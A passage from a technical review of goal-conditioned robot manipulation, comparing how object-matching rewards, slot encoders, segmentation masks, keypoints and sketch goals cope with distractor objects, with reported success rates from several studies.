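Suppose the goal image shows a red cube at (0, 0), a blue cube at (4, 0) and a can at (2, 3). Someone has since removed the can, so the scene contains only the cubes, both already in place. The cubes contribute nothing to the distance, but the can in the goal image must still be matched to something.

When objects are matched by position, the can's nearest counterpart is either cube, at a distance of √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6. Summing the distances in both directions, instead of averaging them, keeps the arithmetic simple and gives a total of 3.6, which no arrangement of two cubes can lower. But moving the red cube to the can's position also gives 3.6, because the can then has a perfect match and the red cube's goal is 3.6 from its nearest counterpart. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the correct arrangement.

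The standard Chamfer distance squares the distances, which makes this worse. With both cubes in place, the total is 13. If the red cube moves a third of the way towards the can, to about (0.67, 1), its squared distance is 1.4 to its goal and 5.8 to the can. The distance from the cube to its nearest goal adds another 1.4, for a total of 8.7. The best arrangement now has a cube out of place, because squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones. Averaging changes the numbers but not this result.

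| Rule | Total with both cubes in place | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Match by position, plain distance | 3.6 | Both cubes in place, tied with either cube at the can's position |
| Match by position, squared distance | 13 | One cube a third of the way to the can |
| Match by appearance, fixed penalty | The penalty | Both cubes in place |

Haramati and colleagues use the rule in the last row. If neither cube looks enough like the can, the can adds the same penalty wherever the cubes are, so it doesn't change which arrangement is best. Matching by appearance also prevents a perfect score when the red and blue cubes have swapped places, which matching by position would allow.

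Now suppose the can is still on the table, at (2, 5). Every rule matches it to the can in the goal image, 2 away. This adds 2 in each direction, or 4 with squared distances, and the agent can remove all of it by pushing the can to (2, 3). The best arrangement therefore includes moving the can, even though the user cares only about the cubes. The right matching rule makes the can harmless only if the agent can't move it.

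A can may appear in the scene but not in the goal image. If the fixed penalty also applies to such objects, the agent can avoid the penalty by knocking the can off the table or covering it with its arm.

The classifier would solve all three cases by discarding the can, but it would keep a stray cube. It recognises kinds of object by appearance and doesn't change with the goal, so it can't pick out one cube among several.

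### Success by number of cubes

Haramati and colleagues tested the method in simulation, counting an attempt as successful only if every cube ended close to its goal. A policy that received the whole image as a single vector learned to push one cube but failed with two or more. The table compares SMORL, which they adapted to use the same particles and two cameras, with two versions of their method, one trained with a reward based on the true cube positions and the other with the Chamfer reward.

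| Cubes | True positions as reward | Chamfer reward | SMORL, image-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 76.5% | 83.8% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 58.0% | 50.9% |

All the policies received images, so the gap between the first two columns comes from the reward. Haramati and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the particles and to cubes hiding one another, which is more likely with more cubes. SMORL's reward follows one object at a time, so a hidden cube disturbs it less often, but SMORL does not model how the cubes affect each other.

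The remaining tests used policies trained with a reward based on true positions, so they measure how well the policy handles sets of objects, not how well the Chamfer reward works. One policy was trained on three cubes and then tested on one to six, with 400 attempts for each number of cubes.

| Cubes in the test | All cubes in place | Average share of cubes in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
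| 2 | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 82.6% |

Much of the fall in the middle column comes from requiring every cube to reach its goal position. If each of six cubes independently had an 82.6% chance of getting there, all six would do so only 32% of the time. Policies trained on one or two cubes got much worse as soon as the researchers added another.

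A theorem gives a reason to expect gradual decline. It assumes that the true value of an action is an average over objects, weighted in the same way as in self-attention. Suppose that, with up to M objects, a network's values are within ε of the truth and its attention weights within δ. With k more objects, where k is less than M, its error is at most

3ε + δ(3(M + k) + 2) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.98, M = 3 and k = 2, this is 3ε + 850δ. Since no value can exceed 50 in this setting, the bound is informative only if the attention weights are very accurate. It also covers at most five cubes for a policy trained on three, though the measured average reward did fall roughly linearly up to six.

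Two other demonstrations are relevant to distractors. In one, the goal image contained cubes in colours that were absent from the scene, like the stray can. The agent ignored them and moved the other cubes to their goals, although Haramati and colleagues give no success rate. In the other, the goal image showed three cubes of different colours and the scene had twelve, four of each colour. The agent gathered the four cubes of each colour around the goal of that colour.

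The researchers correctly present the second result as sorting. But if the user had wanted only one red cube moved, the other three, which the agent also moved, would have been controllable distractors. The policy learned from a reward in which every cube had a goal, so nothing in training taught it to leave one alone. The agent would probably also move a second mug that looked like the first.

### Object vectors against whole-image encoders

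Object vectors might still help a policy ignore clutter even if nothing marks the relevant object. Chapin and colleagues tested this in 2025 and 2026 with policies that imitate demonstrations. These policies received no goal images, so they were tested only with distractors in the live camera view.

In *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, a simulated arm had to push a red cube to a target among other objects. The table shows success rates for SAVi's slots and for R3M, which encodes the whole image as one vector. A third encoder, DINO, scored zero throughout.

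| Scene | R3M | SAVi |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training scenes | 88% | 69% |
| New distractor colours | 26% | 55% |
| New background colours | 70% | 60% |
| New distractor sizes | 76% | 56% |

R3M did better in every scene except the one with new distractor colours, where its success rate fell by more than half. On the harder task of picking up the cube and holding it at a set position, SAVi succeeded 56% of the time in the unaltered scene and 44% to 51% of the time in the altered ones. R3M and DINO never succeeded at this task, and none of the three could put the cube in a bin. SAVi may have done better partly because it had trained on images from these tasks, while the other two encoders had not.

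The larger comparison in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* used tabletop tasks from the MetaWorld simulator. DINOSAUR and VIDEOSAUR apply slot attention to features from DINOv2. Theia keeps separate features for each image patch, and its training combined several vision models, including CLIP.

| Encoder | Familiar scene | New distractors | New textures | New lighting |
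|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIDEOSAUR, trained on robot video | 76% | 49% | 35% | 65% |
| DINOSAUR, trained on robot video | 76% | 46% | 36% | 65% |
| DINOSAUR, trained on photographs | 73% | 21% | 48% | 71% |
| Theia | 75% | 65% | 28% | 48% |
| DINOv2 | 71% | 11% | 3% | 39% |
| R3M | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The slot encoders performed best with new textures and lighting, but Theia performed best with new distractors. Chapin and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training on captions helps Theia's policy ignore irrelevant patches. The three best encoders' distractor scores varied by 10 to 14 points between training runs, so Theia's lead over the slot encoders is uncertain.

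On a real robot, the VIDEOSAUR policy's success fell from 72% to 58% with new lighting, 50% with new textures, and 24% with distractors. Theia's success was 32% both with and without distractors. A slot encoder can put the background in separate slots, but another object on the table gets the same kind of slot as the target. Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that the slots have no link to meaning and that some of them captured distractors.

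*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) repeats most of the simulated results and adds tests on a different real robot. With distractors, a policy using DINOSAUR trained on robot video succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 15% for the best whole-image or patch encoder and 6% for Theia. The two real-robot tests therefore gave conflicting results for Theia, which led by 4 attempts in the first. DINOSAUR led by about 11 attempts in the second, and each test used about 50 attempts per condition.

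### Merged, split and hidden objects

*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* attributes some of the harm from distractors to slot merging, in which features of a distractor end up in the slot that should hold only the target or the gripper. This happens when the scene contains more objects than slots.

Adding slots helps the policy handle distractors, but too many can make it less successful in familiar scenes. With the usual ten slots, the policy succeeded in 76% of attempts in familiar scenes and 46% with distractors. With four, success with distractors fell to 34%. With 20, it rose to 60%, but success in familiar scenes dropped to about 61%. When a scene has few objects, the spare slots split them into parts, and the policy has to identify which vectors belong to the same object.

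Merging two objects into one slot can also change what the agent tries to do. When Haramati and colleagues replaced their particles with ten slots, the model often put two cubes into one slot. The agent then learned to push both cubes to the midpoint between their goals, and its success rate was about 0%. The network could infer only one position from a single slot, so the midpoint was probably the best it could do.

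The particle representation works poorly for unfamiliar shapes and colours. The model had trained only on cubes, so it represented a long block as several cubes placed together. Policies that succeeded 91.9% of the time with cubes succeeded 40.3% of the time when the blocks were twice as long, and 2.6% when they were also twice as wide. The model also represented unfamiliar colours as the nearest known ones, such as brown as green and orange as yellow. With new colours, success fell to between 38% and 55%. The matching rule can then fail to distinguish two different objects, or the model can give an object different colours in the scene and the goal image.

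### Positions relative to an anchor

An object's position in the image also changes when the camera moves. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes every object relative to one chosen object, the anchor. The method subtracts the anchor's position and velocity from those of every object, and rotates the result if the anchor has a heading. If the anchor is a tray at (3, 1), a mug at (5, 1) has a relative position of (2, 0). That position stays the same if a camera movement shifts both objects by 1.

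One study trained agents to play 13 Atari games from lists of objects. With absolute positions, a transformer scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 is human level. With relative positions, the same network scored 1.10, compared with 0.69 for an agent that used pixels. Shifting the image at test time cut the absolute version's score by half and the relative version's by about 1%.

In a game of tag, where the agent had to catch one target among moving distractors, the relative version made 22.4 catches per attempt and the absolute version made 1.8. The relative version had trained with five distractors and did just as well with none or ten. Its performance depended heavily on the anchor. It made 22.4 catches with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target, but only 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a distractor.

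These agents learned which objects to ignore from the game's reward, and each object came with a label for its type. Derstroff and colleagues also chose each anchor by hand and assumed a perfect object detector. They did not use goal images. With a goal image, measuring positions relative to the tray would cancel a sideways shift of the camera, but a displaced second mug would still add to the goal distance. To exclude the second mug, someone has to select the first, for instance with a segmentation mask.

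## Masks and keypoints: cutting the goal down to the object

A method that has a mask of an object can delete the rest of the image before it computes a goal distance. Keypoints reduce the object further, to the positions of a few points on it. Both approaches remove distractors such as wallpaper before the comparison, so no embedding has to learn to ignore them. But the method has to find the right object first, and a mistake there affects every later step.

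### Deleting the background and the arm

In ROLL, Wang and colleagues obtain their mask without any labels from people:

1. The robot arm moves at random over an empty table while a camera records 2,000 images.
2. A statistical model learns the usual range of colours at each pixel and treats anything outside that range as foreground. Only the arm moves in these recordings, so the foreground is the arm.
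3. These foreground pixels serve as labels for training a second network to recognise the arm.
4. Someone puts objects on the table. The first model now marks both the arm and the objects, and subtracting the arm leaves the objects.

Unlike slots, the result is a single image of all the objects, with nothing to tell one from another.

ROLL then uses two autoencoders. One encodes the whole camera image, which the policy needs in order to control the arm. The other encodes only the image of the objects, and supplies the goal and the reward:

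r = −‖z_t − z_g‖²

where z_t and z_g are the embeddings of the objects in the current scene and in the goal image. The arm therefore adds nothing to the goal distance.

The goal image goes through the same steps, so it has to show the same background from the same position. If someone took it in brighter light, the table's colours could fall outside their usual range, and the mask might include the table.

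### Remembering an object behind the arm

Deleting everything but the objects causes a new problem when the arm hides the puck. The image is then nearly empty, and its embedding doesn't reflect where the puck is.

Wang and colleagues therefore pass the embeddings through an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one frame to the next. To train it, they take a recording, delete some of the puck's pixels in frame t, and encode both versions of the recording. The matching loss penalises any difference from that frame onwards:

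L = (1 / (T − t + 1)) Σ ‖z_i − z*_i‖², for i from t to T

Here T is the last frame, z_i comes from the original recording, and z*_i comes from the damaged one. The network can keep this loss low only by inferring the puck's position from earlier frames.

To check this, they deleted 85% of the puck's pixels in a frame, then searched a set of undamaged frames for the one with the closest embedding. The puck in that frame was on average about 1 cm from its true position. The error was 2.2 cm with the LSTM but no matching loss, and 3.1 cm with the autoencoder alone.

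### What ROLL's tests cover

The tests covered five simulated tasks: pushing a puck, pushing it around fixed hurdles in two layouts, opening a door and picking up a ball. ROLL ended closer to the goal than Skew-Fit, RIG's successor, on every task except the door, where they were about equal. The difference was especially large with the hurdles. When the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places, Skew-Fit matched the arm's position but not the puck's.

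Wang and colleagues also tested ROLL with parts removed, on the hurdle task where the arm often hides the puck. Without the matching loss, the agent learned more slowly and less reliably. Without both the matching loss and the LSTM, it learned very poorly, and when the reward came from the whole image, it didn't learn at all.

The distractors in these tests were the arm and things that never move. None of the tasks had a movable object that the agent should leave alone, such as the second mug, which ROLL's mask would keep.

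### Marking the target at every step

In *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the goal image with a mask of the target object. A detector produces the mask for each new picture from a camera near the robot's gripper. They add this black-and-white mask to the colour image as a fourth channel, and the policy receives the three most recent four-channel images.

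The mask can also supply the reward, because the target fills more of the picture as the gripper gets closer. If R′ is the fraction of the image that the mask covers, the reward is

R = 2 / (1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1

The reward is 0.05 when the apple covers 1% of the image, 0.46 at 10%, and 0.99 at 50%, so it rises fastest while the apple is still far away and small. The agent also loses 1 at every step, which encourages it to hurry.

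An extended version of the study, *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), points out that this reward assumes a camera that moves with the robot. With a fixed camera, the apple stays the same size in the image however close the gripper gets.

The main simulated test used 20 everyday objects, 15 for training and five held back. Each scene contained several of them, and the arm had to come within 10 cm of the chosen one. With perfect masks from the simulator, the arm succeeded in 99.9% of attempts with both training and held-back objects. A policy that received the target's exact position succeeded in 98.9% of attempts with training objects and 98.8% with held-back ones. Policies that received a close-up photograph of the target, a text embedding or an identifying number learned poorly.

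These policies trained with a reward based on the true distance to the target. In a separate comparison, the mask-size reward worked about as well and made training more stable.

The mask method did slightly worse than using exact positions when a wheeled robot had to drive to a coloured sticker on a wall. If the sticker is out of view, the mask is empty, so the robot first has to learn to turn and look for it.

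### Picking one object out of several

In a harder simulated task, the arm had to grasp one of six kinds of object and lift it 30 cm, with two to four other objects on the table. Shahriar and colleagues gave the mask-size reward only when the mask lay between the gripper's fingers, which taught the agent to line up its grasp. Nine of 11 training runs ended with more than 90% success. With exact positions and a distance reward, only two of 11 did, and in the failed runs the gripper hovered near the target without grasping it.

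The other objects in this test are controllable distractors, and the policies learned to pick up the right object among them. But the reward has no term for the distractors, so the agent isn't directly penalized for knocking one over. The study reports only whether the target was lifted.

### Detected masks and real robots

A real robot needs a detector to produce the mask. Grounding DINO and Detic are detectors that find objects by name, including kinds they were not specifically trained to detect.

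*Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (Wang, Bellinger and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, compares masks with a generic image of the target object. A simulated arm had to reach and grasp an object, and success in the final tests meant touching it with at least one finger. With perfect masks, the arm succeeded 89% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with unfamiliar ones. With the generic image, it succeeded 62% of the time with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones.

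The next table shows what happened with Grounding DINO's masks, which were rectangles around the detected object.

| Masks in training | Masks in testing | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar object alone | With one other object | With two others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Grounding DINO | 90% | 82% | 79% | 67% |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | 21% | 28% | 22% | 24% |

Using the detector at test time did not measurably reduce success with familiar objects. With unfamiliar ones, success fell as more objects were added to the table, which the researchers attribute to the detector marking the wrong object more often. Training on the detector's masks gave far worse results. The reward in this study was based on the true distance to the target, even when the mask marked a different object. Frequent mask errors therefore give the policy little incentive to follow the mask.

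Shahriar and colleagues applied the same approach to a real robot. They trained a policy in simulation with perfect masks and ran it with Grounding DINO. The arm reached familiar objects in 96% of 25 attempts, and its success rate was 92% on each of two sets that included unfamiliar objects. Success meant coming within 15 cm, a looser standard than the 10 cm used in simulation.

They trained a second arm from scratch in the real world, with the detector supplying both the goal and the reward. With Detic as the detector, the arm learned to reach any of four objects within 60,000 steps. With Grounding DINO, the arm failed, because the detector often marked things that weren't the target and the agent learned to collect reward from the false masks.

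### Which object, but not where it goes

If the user wants a mug on a tray, Shahriar and colleagues' mask can mark the mug, even with a second mug beside it, as long as the detector can tell them apart. Wang, Bellinger and colleagues describe targets with phrases such as "apple on the right", which would also work for mugs. But the mask contains nothing about the tray. In the lifting task, the reward specified raising the object 30 cm, and the mask went blank as soon as both fingers touched the target.

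ROLL has the opposite gap, because its goal image records where every object should end up but doesn't mark which one matters. Combining the two would mean applying a mask of the chosen mug to both the current scene and the goal image. The goal distance would then depend on that mug's position and not on the second mug's. Masks can help other similarity measures in the same way, as they did when the video-replanning study removed the background before comparing images.

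### Telling similar objects apart

*Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation* (Meng, Qin et al., 2026) uses SAM3, the latest Segment Anything model, to distinguish objects of the same kind. SAM3 outlines objects in an image that match a short phrase such as "red can", but it struggles with "red Wontae strawberry juice can" when similar cans are nearby.

The method teaches SAM3 to recognise a particular object without changing the model. SAM3 converts the phrase it is given into vectors called prompt tokens. The method learns a matrix that adjusts these tokens for one object, and stores the result for later use. The training pictures are made from up to 60 phone photographs of each object on a plain background. A program cuts out the objects and pastes them into crowded scenes, some without the target, so that the adjusted tokens learn to find the target and reject other objects. Each object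 takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

Meng and colleagues tested this on 30 objects, including several kinds of can, cup, lid and box. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true masks, where 100% is a perfect match. They also asked SAM3 to find each object in pictures that didn't contain it, and counted how often it correctly found nothing.

| Test pictures | Overlap, text phrase | Overlap, learned tokens | Correct rejections, text phrase | Correct rejections, learned tokens |
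|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.2% | 93.0% | 81.0% | 93.1% |
| More crowded | 57.5% | 83.3% | 85.6% | 92.5% |

With the text phrase, a robot looking for a missing can would be shown some other object about one time in five on the standard pictures.

The policy receives the features that SAM3 computed inside the mask and the position and size of a box around the object, rather than the whole image. It receives these for both the object to move and its destination, such as a can and a basket. Shahriar and colleagues' mask lacks the destination.

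### Robot tests with distractors and look-alikes

Meng and colleagues compared this input with whole images in two standard methods for imitating demonstrations, Diffusion Policy and ACT. They also tested S²-Diffusion, an earlier method whose masks cover a whole category, such as all cans. Each method learned from 120 demonstrations per task on a real robot, then attempted each task 30 times: ten with the target alone, ten with two unrelated objects beside it and ten with two similar objects.

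| Method | Can into a box | Box into a shelf | Lid onto a cup | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, whole images | 15/30 | 13/30 | 10/30 | 38/90 |
| S²-Diffusion, category masks | 22/30 | 19/30 | 14/30 | 55/90 |
| Diffusion Policy, learned tokens | 30/30 | 27/30 | 28/30 | 85/90 |
| ACT, whole images | 14/30 | 18/30 | 10/30 | 42/90 |
| ACT, learned tokens | 26/30 | 28/30 | 25/30 | 79/90 |

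With only the target object in the scene, every method succeeded in 66% to 93% of attempts. Adding unrelated objects sharply reduced the success of the two whole-image policies but not of the three methods that use masks. Adding similar objects also reduced S²-Diffusion's success, and all the methods without learned tokens then succeeded in only 13% to 50% of attempts. Category masks are therefore enough when the distractor is a different kind of object, such as a bowl beside the mug, but a policy needs a way to identify the particular object when there is a second mug.

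The policy also worked on objects it hadn't trained on. When the researchers swapped in the tokens of another can, box or lid and left the original object beside the new one, the Diffusion Policy version succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts and the ACT version in 23.

These are direct tests of controllable distractors. An attempt counted as a success if the robot chose the right object and finished the task, so the robot could still have nudged a neighbouring object in a successful attempt. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that ignores irrelevant objects may be poor at avoiding them. ReOI, by contrast, pasted removed objects back into its predicted images before checking for collisions.

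### Masks as plans

A mask can describe a goal by showing where the object should end up. *Mask2Act* (Zhang and Ma, 2024) trains a planner network to predict such masks from ordinary video without recorded actions.

Several existing models produce the training masks. Grounding DINO draws boxes around the objects named in the task description, SAM turns these into outlines in one frame, and a video tracker follows the outlines through the remaining frames. The planner takes the task description and recent images and produces a vector that represents the plan. A decoder combines this vector with an object's current mask to predict the object's mask in the next frame. In a second stage, another network learns to turn the plan into actions from a small number of robot recordings.

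Other methods predict whole future images or the paths of individual points. Zhang and Ma argue that predicting images wastes effort on texture, lighting and distractors, and that the paths of points in a 2D image leave out depth and the object's shape. They report that their method did significantly better across 50 simulated tasks than others that learn from video.

In the mug and tray example, a predicted mask would show the mug's outline over the tray, and the planner would not have to predict where the second mug goes. But this again works only if Grounding DINO can identify the right mug from the task description.

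### A few points instead of an object

Keypoint goals discard the object's outline as well. In Manuelli, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *kPAM*, a person chooses a few meaningful points for a whole category of objects and writes the goal as conditions on their positions. To put any mug upright on a table, two points are enough, one at the centre of the bottom and one at the centre of the top. The robot looks for a movement T, made up of a shift and a rotation, that meets two conditions:

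- the bottom point lands on the target position: ‖T p_bottom − p_target‖ = 0
- the line from bottom to top is as close to vertical as possible, which means minimising (1 − v · u)²

Here v is the unit vector along the mug's axis after the movement, and u is the unit vector pointing straight up. An upright mug has a cost of 0, one tilted by 60 degrees has a cost of 0.25, one lying on its side has a cost of 1 and an upside-down one has a cost of 4. The calculation doesn't use the mug's colour, pattern or handle. If the direction of the handle matters, the person can add a third point.

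The usual alternative was to give the object a target pose, meaning a position and an orientation, based on a standard model of a mug. This can fail when mugs differ in size. If the standard mug is 10 cm tall, its centre should be 5 cm above the table. A 14 cm mug with its centre at that height would have its bottom 2 cm below the table's surface. The condition on the bottom point avoids this for a mug of any height.

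One network finds each object in the image, and another locates its keypoints in three dimensions using a camera that also measures depth. A solver then calculates T, and a separate program plans how to grasp the object. Labelling the training scenes took less than four hours.

### How well kPAM worked

The robot handled only objects that weren't in its training data. In 100 attempts to place 20 shoes on a rack, it failed twice, both times because the keypoints were wrong. When it put 40 mugs on a shelf, all but two attempts ended within 5 cm of the target. It hung all the normal-sized mugs on a rack by their handles, but succeeded only half the time with very small ones, where a total error of 1 to 1.5 cm was enough to miss.

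One mug ended upside down. It had been lying on its side with the handle hidden, and the detector mistook the top for the bottom. The solver then satisfied the conditions with the two points swapped.

Most of the remaining position error came from the object shifting when the gripper closed. The robot located the keypoints only once, before grasping, and had no camera that could see them afterwards. The follow-up, *kPAM 2.0* (2021), adds feedback during the movement and gives each keypoint a direction.

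kPAM can ignore a lamp, the wallpaper and the second mug because the conditions mention only the chosen mug's points. But in the shoe test and the rack test, the table held one object at a time. The results show that keypoints cope with differences between objects in a category, and leave clutter untested. A person also had to write the conditions. A goal image could supply the target positions instead, if the same detector located the points in it.

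### Letting a language model write the goal

*ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice of both points and conditions. It outlines everything in the scene with SAM, then uses DINOv2 features to divide each outline into up to five regions, whose centres become candidate points. It numbers these points on the image and gives the image to GPT-4o with an instruction such as "pour the tea". GPT-4o writes the conditions as short Python functions that relate the points to each other. A condition holds when its function returns zero or less.

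For example, a function might require the teapot's spout to be within 1 cm of a spot 10 cm above the cup's opening:

f = ‖k_spout − k_cup − (0, 0, 10)‖ − 1

If the spout is at (32, 10, 25) and the opening at (30, 10, 15), f is 2 − 1 = 1, so the condition fails until the robot moves the spout sideways. If someone then moves the cup, the tracked points change, and so does the spout's target position. A robot matching a goal image that shows the cup in its old position would instead have to move the cup back.

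GPT-4o divides the task into stages. Some conditions must hold at the end of a stage, such as the spout being above the cup. Others must hold throughout, such as the teapot staying upright while the robot carries it. A solver recalculates the arm's movement about ten times a second, and the robot returns to an earlier stage if a condition stops holding.

ReKep gives a second mug on the table its own candidate points, but the mug affects the goal only if one of the functions refers to them. The solver also penalises movements that would collide with the scene, so ReKep can leave the second mug out of the goal and still discourage collisions with it. Neither Shahriar and colleagues' reward nor Meng and colleagues' policy is designed to do both. The published success rates don't isolate how well this works in clutter.

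Over seven real tasks, with ten attempts each, ReKep succeeded 44.3% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the conditions and 68.6% when people wrote them. An earlier method, VoxPoser, succeeded 10% of the time. This table shows some of the individual results.

| Task | Conditions by GPT-4o | Conditions by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pour tea | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Pour tea, objects moved during the attempt | 2/10 | 4/10 |
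| Put a can in the recycling | 6/10 | 8/10 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Fold a blanket with a person | 4/10 | 7/10 |
| Fold a blanket, objects moved during the attempt | 3/10 | 5/10 |

The 24-point gap between the overall rates comes from errors in turning an instruction into conditions. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so this gap might now be smaller. But about a third of attempts failed even when people wrote the conditions, and a better language model would not prevent those failures.

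*Trajectory-based Diffusion from One-shot Human Video for Generalizable Manipulation* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) returns to full poses, but without a standard model for each category. The method uses SAM2 masks to track the relevant objects through one video of a person, generates a 3D model of each object from a close-up photograph, and records the movement relative to a reference object, such as a cup. The policy trains on many variations of that movement and takes no images as input. It averaged 91.8% on 12 simulated tasks, compared with 79.4% for the best alternative. The simulator supplied the true poses in those tests, so the score doesn't reflect any errors in finding the objects.

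### How errors reach the robot

In each of these methods, one model finds the object, another tracks it, and a third acts on the result. A chain of four steps that each work 90% of the time and fail independently would work only about 66% of the time.

An error at the start of the chain is the most serious. If a detector marks the second mug instead of the first, the robot carries out the wrong task, even if every later step works perfectly. A whole-image embedding that records the second mug distorts the goal distance, but that distance still depends on the first mug as well. Huang and colleagues traced many of ReKep's failures to GPT-4o choosing the wrong points or to the candidate points not including the ones it needed. Even a good recogniser can fail when the view hides the features that identify an object. Meng and colleagues note, for example, that a can seen from above doesn't show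 its brand or flavour.

ReKep failed most often because it lost track of points when something hid them. ROLL fills such gaps from memory, and Meng and colleagues run the search again when the tracker's confidence drops too low. With a mask-size reward, hiding the object also changes the goal. If a bowl covers half of an apple that would otherwise fill 10% of the picture, the reward falls from 0.46 to 0.24. The agent can get it back by pushing the bowl aside, although the user never asked for that.

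A binary mask records only an object's outline, so an opaque cup looks the same full or empty. Less information is lost when the mask only selects which part of the image goes to the next network. ROLL's object image and Meng and colleagues' features keep the selected object's texture and visible contents, but they also keep the shadows and reflections on it, so lighting can still affect the comparison.

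Keypoints discard the most information about the object. In kPAM, a mug with a crack or a stain meets the same two conditions as a clean one. kPAM also assumes that the object keeps its shape while the robot moves it, which Manuelli and colleagues say rules out deformable objects. ReKep can fold clothes by bringing pairs of points together, such as a sleeve's end and the opposite side, but its conditions don't prevent the cloth between the points from wrinkling.

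This is over-invariance, and it comes from the choice of points, so more training data for the detector wouldn't remove it. The last condition in ReKep's pouring task concerns the angle of the teapot, so an empty teapot held at the right angle above the cup would satisfy it.

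## RT-Sketch: leaving irrelevant objects out of the goal

Masks and keypoints remove irrelevant content from an existing goal image. A person who draws the goal can leave that content out from the start. A line drawing of the mug on the tray needn't include the television, the morning light or the second mug. But the policy then has to understand drawings, and robot recordings contain only camera images.

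### Turning recordings into sketches

Sundaresan and colleagues trained a network to make the drawings. They traced the final frames of 500 robot recordings in black lines on a white background, including the tabletop, the drawers and the relevant objects but not the robot's arm. They used these tracings to fine-tune a network that could already turn photographs into line drawings. That network had learned from 1,000 photographs, each drawn by five people. Because people draw the same scene differently, the training compared each output with the closest available drawing.

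The network then supplied the sketches for the 80,000 recordings. During training, a program chose at random between four versions of each final frame:

- the line sketch;
- the line sketch with a blurred copy of the photograph laid over it for colour;
- a copy of the photograph reduced to its edges;
- the photograph itself.

The resulting policy, RT-Sketch, stacks the goal with the six most recent camera images and feeds them into one image network. A transformer then chooses the arm's next movement. Stacking the images lets the policy compare the goal with the scene from the first layer, which Park and colleagues' compressed goals prevented. RT-Sketch learns by imitating the recorded actions, so it has no measure of distance to the goal.

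The sketching network receives only the final frame, not the task, so it has no information about which objects mattered in a particular recording. The person who draws the goal for the robot decides which objects matter.

### The test with extra objects

For comparison, Sundaresan and colleagues trained a policy with the same architecture using only photographs as goals. They tested both policies on 15 scenes in which the robot had to move one object near another, then repeated the tests after adding five to nine other objects to the table.

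Position error in the table is the distance in pixels between the centre of the moved object and its place in a reference photograph. Excessive retrying means the robot kept trying to improve the arrangement, for example by grasping and placing objects again, which could knock things over or undo its progress.

| Scene | Position error, sketch | Position error, goal image | Excessive retrying, sketch | Excessive retrying, goal image |
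|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra objects | 3.49 | 3.89 | 1 of 15 runs | 5 of 15 runs |
| 5 to 9 extra objects | 4.78 | 7.95 | 2 of 15 runs (13%) | 10 of 15 runs (67%) |

The extra objects raised the position error by 37% with sketches and doubled it with goal images. The goal-image policy often picked up the wrong object, such as a blue can instead of a blue bag of chips. It also kept retrying, possibly because its training recordings always ended with a scene that matched the goal image, and a table with extra objects never matches it. But even without extra objects, it retried too much in a third of the runs.

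The position error doesn't include all of the robot's mistakes. An annotator measured it in the frame where the object was best aligned, so it excludes anything the robot spoiled afterwards. It also covers only the object the robot moved. In one run, for example, RT-Sketch chose the right can but knocked over the can it was supposed to place beside it.

Sundaresan and colleagues also asked 62 people unfamiliar with the system to rate videos of the runs from 1 to 7, with 8 to 12 people for each skill. With extra objects on the table, RT-Sketch's ratings were 1.5 times as high as the goal-image policy's for doing the task described, and 1.63 times for putting things where the goal showed them. For the second question, raters watched the video next to a visual goal. If RT-Sketch's visual goal was the sketch, raters had fewer details to find fault with.

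The researchers added the extra objects only to the scene, so neither policy's goal included them. The test therefore covers a bowl that someone put down after the photograph was taken, but not a bowl that was later removed or a second mug that was moved. In the last two cases, the photograph shows something the user doesn't want the robot to reproduce, so leaving the object out of the goal should help most.

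RT-Sketch was trained on four kinds of goal and the other policy on one, and this variety may itself have made RT-Sketch less sensitive to a mismatch. Testing RT-Sketch with the goal photographs in the same 15 scenes would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

On their project page, Sundaresan and colleagues add that a sketch-guided policy set a table as drawn in 10 of 15 trials. They say it also completed the task with people moving around and with spills and stray napkins in view, but give no comparison with goal images.

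### What a drawing loses

In the task of setting cans and bottles upright, both policies put the object in the right place but did not turn it. Their position errors were still low, at 5.08 pixels with sketches and 4.18 with goal images, because the measure does not include orientation. An earlier policy, trained on the same recordings but instructed in words, did set the objects upright, with an error of 7.84 pixels.

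Missing detail in the sketch can't fully explain the failure. A sketch could easily lose the difference between a standing can and a lying one, but the goal-image policy also failed, although the photograph shows that difference. A policy can evidently learn to match an object's position and neglect its orientation even when the goal shows both.

A test with different kinds of drawing, using five runs for each skill, gives clearer evidence about lost detail. When the robot had to move one object near another, the position error was 7.21 pixels with sketches drawn freehand beside the photograph. It was 3.49 with sketches traced over the photograph, 3.45 with colour added and 3.36 with the edge-detected photograph. Losing colour and texture barely changed the error, but losing exact positions doubled it. The ratings didn't drop noticeably when six other people traced the goals.

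Leaving out colour also makes the goal less specific. Sundaresan and colleagues count this as an advantage when any of several fruits would satisfy the goal. But if the scene contains two mugs of the same shape, a black line drawing of one mug on the tray matches both, and the user would have to add colour to show which one to move.

### Drawings without training on drawings

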